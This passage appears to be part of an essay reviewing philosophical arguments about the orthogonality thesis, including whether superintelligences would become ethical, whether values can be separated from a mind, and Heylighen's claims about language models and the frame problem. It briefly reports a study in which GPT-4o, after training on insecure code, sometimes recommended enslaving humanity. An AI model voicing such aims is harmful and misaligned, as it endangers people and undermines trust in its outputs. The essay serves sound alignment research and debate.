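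The ethical part of Petersen's argument depends on how easily software can copy itself. A machine that plans to make paperclips next year may have changed its hardware, copied itself or built a successor by then. It has little reason to care which of these agents counts as itself, as long as they carry on its goal. Petersen adds that the machine should see itself as carrying on its makers' goals, and so interpret "paperclips" as they would. Its makers carry on other people's goals in turn, and he sees no sharp lines between these agents. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which he thinks is very close to ethical reasoning.

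The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to makers. A machine cares about its successors because they will pursue its goal, which gives it no reason to care about a person who wants something else. People also know that evolution shaped them to reproduce, yet they use contraception. Coherence by itself won't make an agent kind. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who coherently seeks to maximise suffering.

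Petersen is more convincing about the vagueness of goals. A real machine might have to interpret its goal as it learned, and the interpretation could greatly affect how it treated people. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He makes an exception for goals that need no interpretation. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and this were enough to produce a superintelligence, he thinks "we would still be in serious trouble".

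### Can values be separated from the rest of a mind?

Armstrong points out that if a machine works by maximising an explicit goal, its makers can replace the goal and keep everything else. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that human values can be replaced this way, and suggests in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) that a value is made up of much of the rest of the mind. A woman who values a friend notices him in a crowd, remembers what they have done together, and has skills that she uses mainly with him. If someone deleted everything she knew about him, she might feel a moment of warmth on meeting him, but it is hard to see how the friendship would still exist. Even liking blueberries depends on knowing what they are, which people learn by using their eyes and hands.

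Benson-Tilsen asks whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate, and answers "Maybe!" His more modest claim is that human values are not separate now. He gives valuing parliamentary government as an example of a less spread-out value. People who hold it want a certain procedure for making decisions, which they can apply to many questions without changing how they think about each one.

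If Benson-Tilsen is right about minds in general, nobody could turn a kind machine into a paperclip maximizer by changing one line of code. But somebody might still build or train a whole mind around paperclips, with habits of attention and skills to match. His argument therefore challenges the idea that goals are a replaceable part more than it challenges the orthogonality thesis. It also suggests that if a value depends on a mind's concepts, learning new concepts could change the value unexpectedly, without the agent deciding to change it.

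Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values from the same texts and favour words that people would find both true and acceptable. Heylighen says that a model asked to design a system that maximised paperclip production would describe machinery and materials but would never suggest using human flesh.

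This may fairly describe how most models answer, but a model's values can later change while it retains the facts it learned alongside them. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it sometimes recommended enslaving humanity but showed no sign of having forgotten what people think of slavery. Heylighen also argues that language models have no goals of their own. If so, they are poor evidence about whether intelligent agents can have strange terminal goals.

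Heylighen's more general argument concerns the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. A machine that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider dangers such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and also how its solutions affected one another, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust. No computer could examine every combination. He thinks people and animals manage because they have many separate values, such as hunger, fear and concern for others, which quickly rule out most options. An agent that considered only paperclips would lack these filters and so, he argues, could not act intelligently.

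But a paperclip maximizer would not have to examine every combination either. It could learn from experience which problems usually matter, as factory managers do. For example, termites matter to anyone who owns a wooden factory, whether or not the owner cares about other people.

Heylighen could answer that factory managers rely on fear and curiosity more than they realise. A machine with limited computing power might work better if it pursued knowledge or safety for its own sake, instead of calculating each time how many paperclips they would bring. If so, a machine that wanted only paperclips would be less capable than one with a mixture of goals, which would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis but not the weak form. It would also give little reason to expect kindness, since a machine could be curious and cautious but indifferent to suffering.
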